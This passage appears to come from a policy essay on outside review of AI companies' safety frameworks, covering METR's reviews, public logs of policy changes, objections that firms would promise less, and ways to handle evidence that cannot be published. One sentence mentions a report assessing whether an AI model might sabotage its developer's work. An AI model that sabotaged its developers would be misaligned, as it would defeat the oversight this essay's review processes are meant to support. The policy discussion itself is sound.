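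Companies can most easily game outside review through their relationship with the reviewer. Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them, and Reuters reports that both had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot with several companies, acknowledges a subtler influence, which is that METR's need for good working relationships affected the process. METR let companies withdraw silently, set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its assessment. METR stands by its conclusions, and they may well be right. A reviewer with guaranteed funding and a legal right of access would have less reason to make such allowances.

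### Whether companies would promise less

A serious objection to keeping a log of policy changes is that companies may make fewer or vaguer promises if they expect critics to compare every change with their old ones. Companies could also be reluctant to record a loosened commitment if each entry brings bad publicity, just as Anthropic's old policy discouraged it from declaring that a model had crossed a threshold.

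The roadmap gives the objection some support. In May, Anthropic decided not to set a new goal for data retention because it thought other internal processes would provide enough pressure. In October, it retired its alignment goal without a dated replacement. Neither decision shows that the public log was the reason. Anthropic also added two policy goals with deadlines on the same day it retired the alignment goal.

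Part of the answer is to judge companies more by whether they kept the records than by whether they loosen a commitment. A company that loosened a threshold after a result it had named in advance would then be judged more favorably than one that had promised nothing. But this works only if customers, regulators and journalists make the distinction, and after a big announcement many of them won't. Leading medical journals began in 2005 to refuse trials that nobody had registered in advance, so trial researchers didn't have to rely on such goodwill. For safety frameworks, only a government could apply similar pressure to every developer. It would also have to require some minimum content, as the EU Code does, so that companies couldn't avoid the pressure by committing to nothing.

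Another worry is that employees may stop putting doubts in writing if they know outsiders will read their messages. Keeping the compulsory part of the log short would help, as would letting reviewers interview staff in private. The day before its agreement with Anthropic became public, METR asked developers to allow such interviews.

### Evidence that nobody can publish

Companies also object that their most important evidence has to stay secret. Detailed results of a weapons test could help someone build a weapon, and a full account of a security project would show thieves where to look. Anthropic redacts its public roadmap partly for this reason, but its full-time staff, board and trust see the complete version.

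Much of what outsiders need is less sensitive than the evidence itself, so a company can usually publish the date of a finding, the kind of test that produced it and the direction it pointed. It can also seal a forecast by publishing a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the document. Anyone who later sees the document can recompute the hash to confirm that the text hasn't changed. Zhu uses such hashes to fix the text of every framework in the study. A company could cheat by sealing several contradictory forecasts and later revealing only the convenient one, so it would have to deposit all of them with a reviewer.

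Outside reviewers can read material that companies withhold from the public. METR (2026) saw the unredacted version of a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage Anthropic's work, and assessed the scope of the redactions and the public reasons for them. In an earlier pilot, METR (2025) used internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees, and tried to mark where its conclusions depended on evidence that readers couldn't see.

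This doesn't fully answer the objection, because the public still has to trust the reviewer. For METR's November study of how fast Anthropic was progressing, the company provided unpublished test scores and interviews, then redacted much of the report. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and might also show other developers how to go faster. Anthropic thus had both a commercial reason and a safety reason for the same redactions, and readers of the public version can't tell whether the safety reason would have been enough. A reviewer who has seen the hidden text can at least give an opinion on whether it would.
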